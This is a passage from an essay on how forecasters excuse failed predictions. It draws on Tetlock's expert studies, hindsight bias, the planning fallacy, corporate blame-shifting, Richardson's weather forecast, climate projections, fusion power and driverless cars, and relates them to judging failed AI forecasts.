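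Some of the defences are hard to combine. If politics is too unpredictable to forecast, an expert has little reason to say that the predicted outcome will still happen. Yet Collins reports that forecasters who began by thinking they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics about it by the end. Vague forecasts make all of these defences easier to use. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which also describes the "almost right" and "off on timing" defences, argues for contests with precise questions partly because it is hard to show that a vague forecast was wrong.

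Tetlock also measured how far the experts should have changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence they should have had afterwards.

Suppose an expert is 70% confident in her view. She thinks an event is 90% likely if she is right and 50% likely if her rivals are. The event doesn't happen. Her confidence should fall to

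0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount their own numbers implied, and hedgehogs by 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end up about 48% confident and a typical hedgehog about 63%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a surprise.

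A small change of mind could still be reasonable if the defences were good. The calculation includes only the outcome, but an expert may later learn of a shock that would have upset anyone's forecast. Tetlock tried to allow for this by adjusting his scoring in favour of experts who said they had nearly been right or had made the right mistake, but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

Another of his results makes bad luck a less convincing excuse. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of foxes. Averaging would not have removed errors caused by an event that surprised everyone. The hedgehogs' errors largely cancelled out, so many of those errors must have come from differences in their views rather than from shared surprises.

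Collins partly defends the experts. The survey had no serious stakes, and many of them probably answered without much thought. People may give up such answers, or invent looser excuses for them, more readily than they would with a forecast they had spent a year on. But he also notes that the experts did no better in their own fields, where they should have had more considered views.

### Remembering a better forecast

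Many of Tetlock's experts didn't need an excuse, because they remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they really had. Baruch Fischhoff had demonstrated this kind of error, now called hindsight bias, in 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and their estimates rose for whichever ending they had read. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still affected their answers.

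Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the same thing in people's memories of real forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were. Later, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened.

Hindsight bias affects critics as well as forecasters. A 1999 CIA chapter on intelligence analysis says that analysts overestimate the quality of their past judgments, while the people who use or investigate their work underestimate it. An investigator who knows an attack happened finds the warning signs obvious. According to the chapter, it is doubtful that anyone can easily overcome these biases, which don't come only from self-interest.

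Hindsight could make the compute explanation seem more certain than it would have seemed in 1970, when McCarthy knew the same machines and disagreed. Anyone who now reads that a computer of 1970 ran at 1 MIPS, and that AI systems only began to succeed on machines thousands of times faster, will find it hard to imagine having thought otherwise. Hindsight could also make the early optimists look more foolish than they were, and today's forecasters more careful by comparison.

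### True excuses and late theses

People can make poor forecasts even if all their excuses for earlier misses are true. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. On average, the students expected to need about 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took about 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely.

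The students had missed deadlines before, so in other experiments Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked people why they had finished past projects late. People mostly blamed causes that were external, temporary and specific to one occasion, such as a computer breaking down. This let them remember a series of late projects without expecting the next one to be late. They were less inclined to blame such causes when other people were late.

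A computer that broke down last spring probably won't break down again next week. But if a project faces ten unrelated risks, each with a one in ten chance of causing a delay, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Even if every past delay had a different cause that has since gone away, the next project will probably still be late, because projects tend to meet some obstacle. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that AI forecasts failed for a reason that no longer applies. They may be right about the reason and still be ignoring this tendency.

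The same research suggests a remedy. In one experiment, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked some students to recall when they usually finished assignments, and then to describe how the next one might go in line with that experience. These students' predictions were not too optimistic. Students who recalled their past assignments without connecting them to the new one were still too optimistic. Observers who predicted how long other people would take made more use of the past, but they expected people to take longer than they did. A critic who dismisses all excuses is therefore likely to be too pessimistic.

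### Explaining away a conflict with nothing at stake

Experts and students both had reputations or plans to protect. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) tested whether people invent explanations even without such a motive, by repeating an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a student called Tom W.

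Participants read a personality sketch of Tom, which the researchers said came from "psychological tests of uncertain validity". It described him as tidy, mechanical and uninterested in other people. Participants ranked nine graduate subjects by how likely he was to be studying each one. They then learned that he was training to teach children with disabilities, and wrote a short explanation of how this fitted with the sketch.

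The simplest explanation was that the sketch was wrong, as the researchers had practically suggested. Few people gave it. A more typical answer was that Tom might have had trouble growing up and wanted to help other children. Each participant also worked through two other cases, one about social relationships and one about physical events. The main analysis covered 119 people and gave these results:

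| Case | Doubted the original report | Invented a further explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 8% | 75% |
| Social | 42% | 47% |
| Physical | 60% | 35% |

The remaining answers mostly expressed surprise or said that the facts made no sense together. Across all three cases, 37% of responses doubted the original report and about 52% added an auxiliary story. These are percentages of responses, not people, since one person could doubt the sketch of Tom and accept another report.

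The cases differ so much that any single figure would be misleading. People readily gave up a doubtful report about physical events but hardly ever gave up one about a personality, possibly because a hidden motive can reconcile almost any two facts about a person, while physical facts leave less room. An AI forecaster can explain a miss in either physical or human terms. Computer speeds are easy to check, but funding decisions and the habits of research laboratories, like Tom's childhood, leave more room for explanation.

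In a second experiment with 29 people, Papakonstantinou and colleagues told participants where each piece of information came from, so that they could easily reject the less credible source. In one case, an anonymous blog post contradicted a report by a respected news outlet. Participants still invented auxiliary explanations in 27% of cases. The credibility of the sources had no detectable effect on how often they did so, but the sample may have been too small to detect one.

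The experiments show that people with no stake in the answer can, when asked, supply a plausible connection between two facts within a few minutes. They don't show that the stories were false or unreasonable. A person who fits the sketch could well become a teacher, and the researchers had asked for a theory connecting the two facts.

### When is it reasonable to protect a belief?

Gershman takes a more favourable view of this habit. Someone who protects a well-supported belief by blaming a different assumption for a failed prediction may look stubborn but be reasoning correctly, as astronomers were when they kept Newton's theory and looked for Neptune.

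His account also requires that only a few possible causes are at all likely, and that a cause nearly always produces its effect. When both conditions hold, a surprising event rules out most of the possible explanations. Those that remain fit the event very well, and may look as if someone invented them for the occasion even though they were not.

Gershman argues that people do think this way. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time, and they inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than that it was unreliable. This inference works well when there is a hidden fault, such as a loose battery in a toy.

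Technology forecasts don't meet these conditions nearly as well. Many things can delay a new technology, and most of them make a delay more likely without guaranteeing one. Someone who looks for a single hidden obstacle will probably find a candidate, even if the forecast missed because of several small delays or because the forecaster always sets her dates too early. Gershman warns that the conditions hold better in some domains than in others.

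Strong belief alone doesn't excuse Tetlock's hedgehogs either, because his calculation started from their stated confidence and so already allowed for it. To justify changing their views by less than he calculated, they would need to have learned something afterwards. Gershman accepts that people also engage in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusions they want. Rational and self-serving people may give the same excuse, so to tell them apart we have to look at what else they do.

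One test is whether experts apply the same standard to other people. Many of Tetlock's experts asked him to excuse a forecast that had nearly come true, but almost none said he should excuse their rivals' near misses too. His 1998 paper, subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right", reports two studies of how experts judge claims that history nearly took a different course. Experts tended to reject claims that undermined a favourite theory about the past and to accept claims that helped excuse a failed forecast. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who preferred simple and definite answers. Experts who judged the claims only on the evidence would have no reason to make this distinction.

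Another test is whether forecasters act on their own explanations. A forecaster who says that her hardware projection caused the miss should trust that projection less, along with any new forecast that depends on it. The students who blamed interruptions for their late work failed this test, because they planned the next project as though nothing would interrupt it.

Looking at several forecasts together also helps. Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, and eight of them fail to happen. She may have a true and detailed explanation for each miss. But if her probabilities were right, the chance of eight or more misses would be about one in 2,400. She should have allowed for coups, illnesses and close votes when she chose 90%, and she didn't allow for enough of them.

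### Which excuses do audiences accept?

An explanation can increase confidence without adding any evidence. Derek Koehler's review of the experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people who explain why something might happen, or just imagine it happening, usually come to think it more likely. In a study from the 1976 American presidential campaign, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Koehler argues that people have to treat an outcome as true for a while to explain it, and then keep seeing the evidence from that point of view. Asking them to explain the opposite outcome can reduce the effect.

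Tetlock's scenario exercise produced a similar effect among experts. He asked them how likely Canada was to break up, first as a simple question and then as many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Their probabilities added up to 100% for the simple question, as they should, but to 158% on average for the detailed scenarios. The total among foxes was 209%, perhaps because people who are good at seeing several sides of a question can imagine a convincing route to almost anything.

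People can also go on believing something they have explained after learning that the evidence for it was false. In experiments published in 1980, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious, but people went on believing in the connection, particularly if they had written down a reason for it. Similarly, anyone who has explained why the three-to-eight-year forecast attributed to Minsky failed may go on thinking of it as a real forecast after learning that he probably never made it.

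These studies concern people who come up with an explanation themselves. People who hear one from someone else may be no more careful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite modelling work suggesting that people find a hypothesis more credible when someone presents it to them than when they think of it themselves.

Financial analysts hear more excuses than most people and have more reason to doubt them. Barton and Mercer (2005), in *To blame or not to blame*, ran an experiment with 124 analysts, using explanations that blamed a company's poor results on temporary outside causes. Mercer said in an Emory University news item (2004) that the idea came from companies that blamed their results on the September 11 attacks. That explanation was credible for an airline, but other companies that used it had no obvious connection to the attacks.

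When the analysts found the explanation plausible, they forecast higher earnings and valued the stock more highly than analysts who received no explanation. When they found it implausible, they forecast lower earnings than analysts who received none. It makes sense that a plausible excuse helps, since a temporary problem should affect future profits less than a permanent one. This also fits the earlier calculation about excuses. The experiment compared explained bad news with unexplained bad news, so it doesn't show that an excuse can leave a company looking better than it did before the bad news.

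Plausible excuses are not always true, however. *Poor performance and the value of corporate honesty* (Chance, Cicon and Ferris, 2015) studied companies that publicly explained a period of bad results. The sample was 150 announcements made between 1993 and 2009, and in slightly more than two-thirds of them the company blamed outside forces (Holmes Report, *Companies that accept responsibility outperform those that deflect blame*). Yet these companies' poor performance was specific to them, as was that of the companies that took responsibility. Afterwards, the companies that took responsibility began to recover, while the others stayed weak.

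Chance, Cicon and Ferris conclude that companies that blame outside factors are not being truthful. This goes a little too far, because a real outside shock can hurt one company much more than its competitors. A rise in fuel prices, for example, is worse for an airline with old planes. But the later results suggest many of the problems lasted longer than the companies implied. Companies that blamed themselves also gave more detail about what had gone wrong, which may mean they understood it better and could fix it.

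Investors seem slow to discount executives' excuses. Zhou (2014), in *The Blame Game*, used a text-analysis program to find sentences in quarterly conference calls in which executives blamed the industry or the economy for bad results. Companies whose executives did this a lot had lower stock returns afterwards, even after he allowed for the general tone of the call. If investors had discounted the excuses immediately, prices would have fallen at once and the excuses would not have predicted later returns. *Executives Blaming External Factors and Market Reactions*, a later version of the research, finds that disappointing earnings and analysts' downgrades also follow such excuses. It also finds that blaming outside causes weakens the link between an executive's performance and the risk of losing the job, so company boards apparently accept the excuses too.

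Other researchers have found investors harder to fool. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How to manage investor reactions to earnings estimates*, the accounting researcher Wei Chen says that companies usually blame bad news on the economy or other outside factors, and that investors often react in the opposite way from what managers intended. Chen studied guidance on future earnings, while Zhou studied calls about results already reported, which may explain part of the difference. Barton and Mercer's experiment suggests another possible reason, that one sample contained a larger share of plausible excuses than the other.

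Readers of AI forecasts have less evidence for judging an excuse than these analysts do. Companies report results every three months, so an analyst soon learns whether a problem was temporary. Someone who accepts an excuse for a failed thirty-year forecast may wait decades to learn whether the excuse was right.

### The flood that did not come

The most famous study of how people react to a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

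No saucers came. Early on the morning of the 21st, Martin announced a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now called the newspapers and tried to win converts, and most of them kept their beliefs. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and will change one to relieve the discomfort. Many writers have since cited the group as proof that a failed prediction can make believers more committed.

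Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Members had been seeking converts well before the deadline. One of them, the physician Charles Laughead, had sent out two press releases about the flood and had lost his job at a university health centre for trying to convert student patients. After the prediction failed, the group soon dissolved and Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered with the group. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

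Other studies had already cast doubt on the general claim. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions did not increase recruitment and in several cases reduced it. He argues that survivorship bias affects some well-known reviews that concluded religious groups usually survive such failures, since a group that breaks up leaves fewer people to study. One influential review counted five groups as survivors, but he found that two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what had happened to another.

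The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on the paper, says that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the decades of work that followed the book. Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in many laboratory experiments, which don't depend on what happened in Martin's living room. But the 1956 study is now close to worthless as evidence about how believers respond to a failed prediction. Its sample was poor from the start because it included so many secret researchers.

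The case still shows how easily someone can produce an excuse. Kelly disputes that Martin's followers went on believing her explanation for the missing flood, but not that she announced it within hours. The researchers interfered so much that even the speed of her excuse is uncertain evidence, but it fits the other research. Explaining a failed prediction seems to be much easier than keeping followers, at least when the prediction was as definite as a flood on a particular day.

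### How often would an unsound method come with a good excuse?

None of these studies measures how likely a forecaster with an unsound method is to find a plausible excuse. About half of the responses in the Tom W. experiments included an auxiliary story, and two-thirds of the companies blamed outside forces. But the participants had no reputation to defend, and the companies had chosen to make an announcement. A professional forecaster has more time, more knowledge and a stronger motive than someone explaining Tom's choice of career, so she is probably more likely to find a plausible excuse.

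The number of available defences also matters. Suppose that after a miss each of Tetlock's seven has an independent 20% chance of sounding plausible. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8^7 ≈ 79%

Even if a forecaster with a sound method always finds a plausible excuse, hearing one multiplies the odds that her method is sound by at most 1/0.79, or about 1.27. The real chances aren't independent, and a missed forecast about computers may be harder to explain away than one about coups. Still, the 70% in the earlier example was a reasonable guess, and perhaps generous to the forecaster.

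The problem is worse for a reader who collects explanations from books and essays, because forecasters who can't explain a miss have little reason to write about it. They may leave the subject altogether, much as a group may break up before any scholar can study it. Nearly all of those who do write about their misses will have an explanation, whether or not their methods were sound. For this reader, a plausible excuse therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and is useful only when it includes something the reader can check.

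## What happened when other fields explained their failed forecasts?

Researchers in other fields have sometimes been able to check why a forecast failed. Meteorologists reran a famous failed forecast with corrected data, and climate scientists compared old projections with the actual changes in greenhouse gases. Explanations for the delays in fusion power and driverless cars have been harder to test.

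### Richardson's impossible pressure rise

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wanted to calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Forecasters of his time looked for an old weather map that resembled the current one and assumed the weather would develop the same way again. Richardson instead divided the air over part of Europe into boxes and calculated how air moving between them would change the pressure and wind. He did the arithmetic by hand while serving as a volunteer ambulance driver in France during the First World War. He tested his method on weather from years earlier, using data from the morning of May 20, 1910.

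In 1922 he published his calculation that the air pressure at a point in Bavaria would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 hPa, so a rise that large is impossible. The real barometer hardly moved, according to a 2007 American Scientist review of a book about the forecast by the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch.

Richardson blamed errors in the wind measurements and thought that smoothing the data would solve the problem. Other people blamed numerical instability, in which errors grow from one step of a calculation to the next because each step covers too much time. Richardson's time step was too long and would have ruined a longer forecast, but it did not cause this failure, because he took only one step and the errors could not build up.

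Lynch found that Richardson was closer to the truth. Pressure at the ground changes when more air flows into the column above than flows out, and the difference is normally tiny. Lynch's talk *Richardson's Forecast* (2004) gives the example of a square of land 15 kilometres across. If the wind enters on one side one metre per second faster than it leaves on the other, the pressure doubles in about four hours. In the real atmosphere, rising pressure pushes air back out long before that happens, so winds and pressures stay closely balanced. Richardson's starting figures were out of balance. In his equations, this imbalance started an enormous wave, and he assumed that the pressure would keep rising at its initial rate for six hours.

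To test this explanation, Lynch wrote a computer program that followed Richardson's method and gave it the same data. *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, a later chapter by Lynch, reports that the program produced a pressure rise of 145.4 hPa, compared with Richardson's 145.1. Lynch then adjusted the starting data slightly to balance the winds and pressures, kept the method the same, and got a fall of 0.9 hPa.

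This is unusually good evidence for an explanation, because Lynch reproduced the failure before he removed it and changed only what he blamed. It is weaker evidence that Richardson could have forecast a storm. *Richardson's forecast*, a chapter of Lynch's book, describes the weather that day as quiet, so a forecast of no change would also have been about right.

The case also resembles the argument about computing power and AI. Richardson guessed that it would take 64,000 people with slide rules to calculate the weather as fast as it happened, and a later estimate put the number at a million. The shortage of computing power was therefore enormous. But a modern computer using Richardson's equations and data produces the same absurd answer, only much faster. Lynch lists three other obstacles: too few observations of the upper air, calculation methods that could become unstable, and a poor understanding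 of the balance between wind and pressure.

Max Margules, a meteorologist in Vienna, had pointed out the main difficulty in 1904, almost twenty years before Richardson published. He showed that nobody could measure winds accurately enough to calculate pressure changes in this way, and he is said to have concluded that forecasting the weather was immoral and bad for a meteorologist's character. He was too pessimistic, since most forecasting programs now use the equation he warned against, after balancing the data.

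### The first computer forecasts

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set up a group at Princeton to forecast the weather by computer. Its members worried about repeating Richardson's result. They could either balance the data or simplify the equations so that the troublesome waves could not arise. Jule Charney, who led the group, simplified the equations, which also greatly reduced the calculation needed. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (1950), Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann reported four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to run on ENIAC, an early electronic computer.

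Meteorologists were impressed by the four ENIAC forecasts, but nobody scored them objectively at the time. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recreated them and compared each with a simple forecast that nothing would change. By the usual measure of average error, the simple forecast was more accurate in three of the four cases. By another score, which measures how well a forecast predicts differences across the weather map, the computer did better in all four, though only barely in the first. Richardson tested the forecasts himself by showing the published maps to his wife, Dorothy, who thought the computer was slightly better on average than assuming no change. He called the forecasts "an enormous scientific advance" on his own result.

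The group's next success, matching a known storm, was a poor guide to how well its models would forecast new ones. Its first model treated the atmosphere as a single layer, which seemed too crude to capture the growth of severe storms. After some tuning, models with two and three layers gave a fairly good account of a storm that had struck the United States at Thanksgiving in 1950, and the central problem of forecasting seemed solved. But the early multi-layer models turned out to be consistently worse than the single-layer one, and forecasters went back to the simpler model.

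Weather forecasters discovered this within a few years because they had new weather to predict every day. Their forecasts have improved steadily since. Lynch estimates that the useful range of a forecast has grown by about a day per decade.

### Rescoring old climate projections

A climate projection is a forecast of how much the world will warm if greenhouse gases and other influences change in a certain way. Scientists measure the combined effect of these influences as forcing, which is the change they cause in the balance between the energy the earth receives and the energy it gives off. A projection can therefore be wrong because scientists expected the wrong forcing or because their model responds to forcing incorrectly.

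In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated errors in the models from errors in the expected forcing in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten projections were consistent with the warming observed over the same years. When the researchers adjusted for the difference between expected and actual forcing, 14 were consistent.

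They did not run the old models again. Instead they compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing, using the formula

implied response = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

Suppose a scientist expects forcing to rise by 1.5 watts per square metre and projects 0.9°C of warming, but forcing rises by only 1.2 and the world warms by 0.7°C. The projection was almost 30% too warm. A doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, so the projection implied about 2.2°C of warming per doubling (3.7 × 0.9 / 1.5). The observed warming also implies about 2.2°C per doubling (3.7 × 0.7 / 1.2), so the model was right about how the climate responds to forcing.

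The best-known real case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, presented to the US Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought perhaps the most plausible of three, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it really did. Correcting for this reduces the error to about 21% (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), so the wrong forcing accounts for a little more than half of the excess. The rest is within the uncertainty of the observations. Some of it probably arises because the model figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea, which have risen more slowly.

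The same calculation can take credit away from a forecaster. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched later temperatures very well, but only because two errors cancelled. His model warmed too much for a given amount of forcing, probably because it left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat. He also expected too little forcing, because he left out everything except carbon dioxide. The table gives some of the skill scores, on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change:

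| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen's middle scenario, 1988 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Rasool and Schneider failed both tests, so wrong forcing can't excuse their projection. Their model responded too weakly.

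This is a fair test of a conditional forecast. Climate scientists usually stated which forcing they assumed, and Hansen published three scenarios because he could not know which would come closest. Other researchers have since estimated the actual forcing without relying on the old models. Hausfather and colleagues also applied one rule to every projection, including those that already looked good, whereas people who make excuses usually examine only their failures. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* uses the same two comparisons.

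The rise from 10 to 14 still makes the improvement look larger than it was, since the average skill score didn't change. A projection counted as consistent if its difference from observations could plausibly be zero, and uncertainty about past forcing made that test easier to pass. The method also assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing. It works badly when the assumed forcing was very different from the actual forcing, as in Hansen's lowest scenario, where forcing stopped growing after 2000.

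Rescoring does not make the original dated forecasts more accurate. A model with perfect physics would still project the wrong temperature for 2020 if its developers expected far too much carbon dioxide by then (RealClimate, 2019). Someone who used Hansen's middle scenario in 1988 to plan for 2017 would have planned for too much warming, whether Hansen was wrong about physics or about emissions. Predicting the temperature in a particular future year still requires predicting emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth.

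Nobody could have rescored the early AI forecasts this way in 1980, because computers were still so much less powerful than a brain that there was no way to divide the forecasts.

### Fusion power and its missing budget

Fusion reactors would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Critics often say fusion is always the same number of years away. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, says its proponents have spent the last sixty years promising it in thirty years, while *Examination of the United States domestic fusion program*, an MIT thesis, gives the figure as forty years.

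The official American forecast was more careful than that. The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published several dates for a demonstration power plant, each of which depended on funding. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave five levels of effort:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never |
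| Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

The planners estimated the total cost at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. They said the dates depended on results in physics and engineering, and gave a range of 1993 to 2005 even if they got the money.

In 1980 Congress passed an act that set a goal of demonstrating fusion power by 2000. But Nuclear News (2002) notes that President Carter signed it just as the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried it out. According to Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), funding fell between 1985 and 1988, and Congress gave the programme 40% less than it requested for 1996. For 1987 the reference plan called for $835 million in 1978 dollars, but the administration requested $333 million, worth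 roughly a quarter of the planned amount after inflation. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, by Stephen Dean, who chaired the planning committee in 1976, adds that the country built no major test machine after the one already under way when the plan appeared.

The funding shortfall is a good excuse for fusion missing its forecast date. The planners said in advance that the date depended on funding, anyone can look up the budgets, and the shortfall was huge. The cuts also came largely from outside fusion research, because energy had become less urgent. If Congress had cut funding because experiments were going badly, the cuts would have been evidence against the plan.

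But the lack of money also left the plan's main claim untested. With so little funding, the country would probably have had no demonstration plant by 1998 whether or not $15 billion would have been enough, so its absence is hardly evidence either way. The government's own auditors said in GAO (1979) that nobody knew whether fusion would become a viable commercial source of energy.

The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of money held fusion back. The power produced in laboratory experiments rose about 100 million-fold in twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s, which supports the funding explanation because researchers were making progress even with reduced budgets. But ITER, a very large experimental reactor that an international partnership is building in France, has been delayed despite a great deal of funding. Physics Today's *How long is the fuse on fusion* put its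 cost at more than $10 billion and its planned start at 2019. In 2024 the ITER organisation moved the start of research to 2034. A project with several governments as partners may be slow for reasons unrelated to physics, but money was clearly not the only obstacle.

Later planners kept making similar forecasts. In 1995 a review panel endorsed a goal of a demonstration fusion reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040. The American Institute of Physics reported that the panel found this goal reasonable "if the necessary funds are available". Over 19 years, the reference date had slipped by 27 years. The budget fell again almost immediately. As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. In 2022 a laser experiment in California released more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel, but the facility as a whole used far more energy than the experiment produced.

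By 1995 forecasters had good reason to expect that Congress would not provide the money. To give a realistic date, they should have predicted the budget instead of assuming full funding.

### Driverless cars

Driverless car companies missed their dates despite having plenty of money. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for taxi services in 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in 2024.

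The usual explanation is that ordinary driving is fairly easy to automate but rare situations are not, and there are an enormous number of them. A car that has handled thousands of miles of normal traffic can look almost finished when most of the work remains. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation had warned in 2016 about a closely related problem, which is how much driving it takes to show that a car is safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would drive 300 million miles without a fatal accident would be

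e^(−3) ≈ 5%

A company would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. When these deadlines arrived, no company had driven anywhere near that far without a human at the wheel.

If rare situations were the main obstacle, driverless cars should have succeeded first where such situations are less common, such as in well-mapped suburbs with wide roads and good weather, and they did. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco and other cities over the next few years. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Slow regulators are a less convincing explanation, because Arizona had placed few restrictions on driverless cars and the service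 there still grew slowly.

Whether the original forecasts were badly wrong depends on what they meant. A forecast of driverless taxis in a few American cities by 2020 was only slightly too early, but forecasts that people would stop learning to drive, or that a car could go anywhere without human help, had still not come true in 2026.

The forecasters also reacted differently to their misses. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, and said the first ones would have narrow uses because the problem was so complex. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. Musk wrote in 2021 that he had not expected the problem to be so hard, but that the difficulty was "obvious in retrospect". This was a good explanation for his earlier misses, but accepting it had little visible effect on his next forecast. In July 2025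 he said that Tesla's robotaxis would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year. When the year ended, they served parts of two metropolitan areas, with Tesla employees on board.

### How accurate are long-range technology forecasts?

Four cases can't show how often forecasts of this kind succeed. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found that both defenders and critics of long-range forecasting usually list a few old predictions whose outcomes support their view. He looked for better evidence in studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned one such study, but concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

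Some forecasts are hard to check because their wording is vague. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others that year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might count, and so might a program that could only pass an intelligence test. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The actual figure was about 370.

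Even precise forecasts rarely come with a probability. Getting half of their predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50% confident in each, but a bad one for someone who was 90% confident. Researchers also seldom have a simple rival forecast, such as a continuation of the existing trend, to show how hard the questions were. Most old forecasting projects had no plan to check their results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

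Muehlhauser also found that very few studies could show what had made some forecasts more accurate than others. This is a serious problem for anyone who explains a failed forecast, because they are claiming to know what made it inaccurate. Lynch could test an explanation of Richardson's failed forecast by changing one thing in the calculation and running it again, but there is no way to test what a larger fusion budget would have done in the 1970s.

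One collection that Muehlhauser lists does have a clear result. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to score the list and published the results in 2002. Fewer than half the predictions had come true on time, but about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, a far higher share than in other fields. Albright attributed their higher accuracy to long, steady improvement in the underlying technology.

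This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters who rely on trends in computing power. But the list was about what people would do with better computers, such as using them widely in business, and most of these uses did not require an unknown scientific advance. Simon and Minsky also made forecasts about computers, and theirs were wrong despite the same steady improvement in computing power. The experts also had to interpret many vague predictions, so the 80% figure is less exact than it looks.

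William Ascher studied past American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology in *Forecasting* (1978), and found that their accuracy depended much more on their core assumptions than on how sophisticated their methods were. Many forecasters kept using outdated assumptions, a habit he called "assumption drag". After the Second World War, for example, American population forecasters were slow to stop assuming the low birth rates of the 1930s, even though the baby boom had begun.

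Ascher's finding makes it more plausible that a missed forecast had a sound method and a bad input. It also means that replacing the bad input helps only temporarily, because the forecaster's other assumptions can also become outdated, and she may not notice which one has until the next forecast misses.

### Which explanations improved later forecasts?

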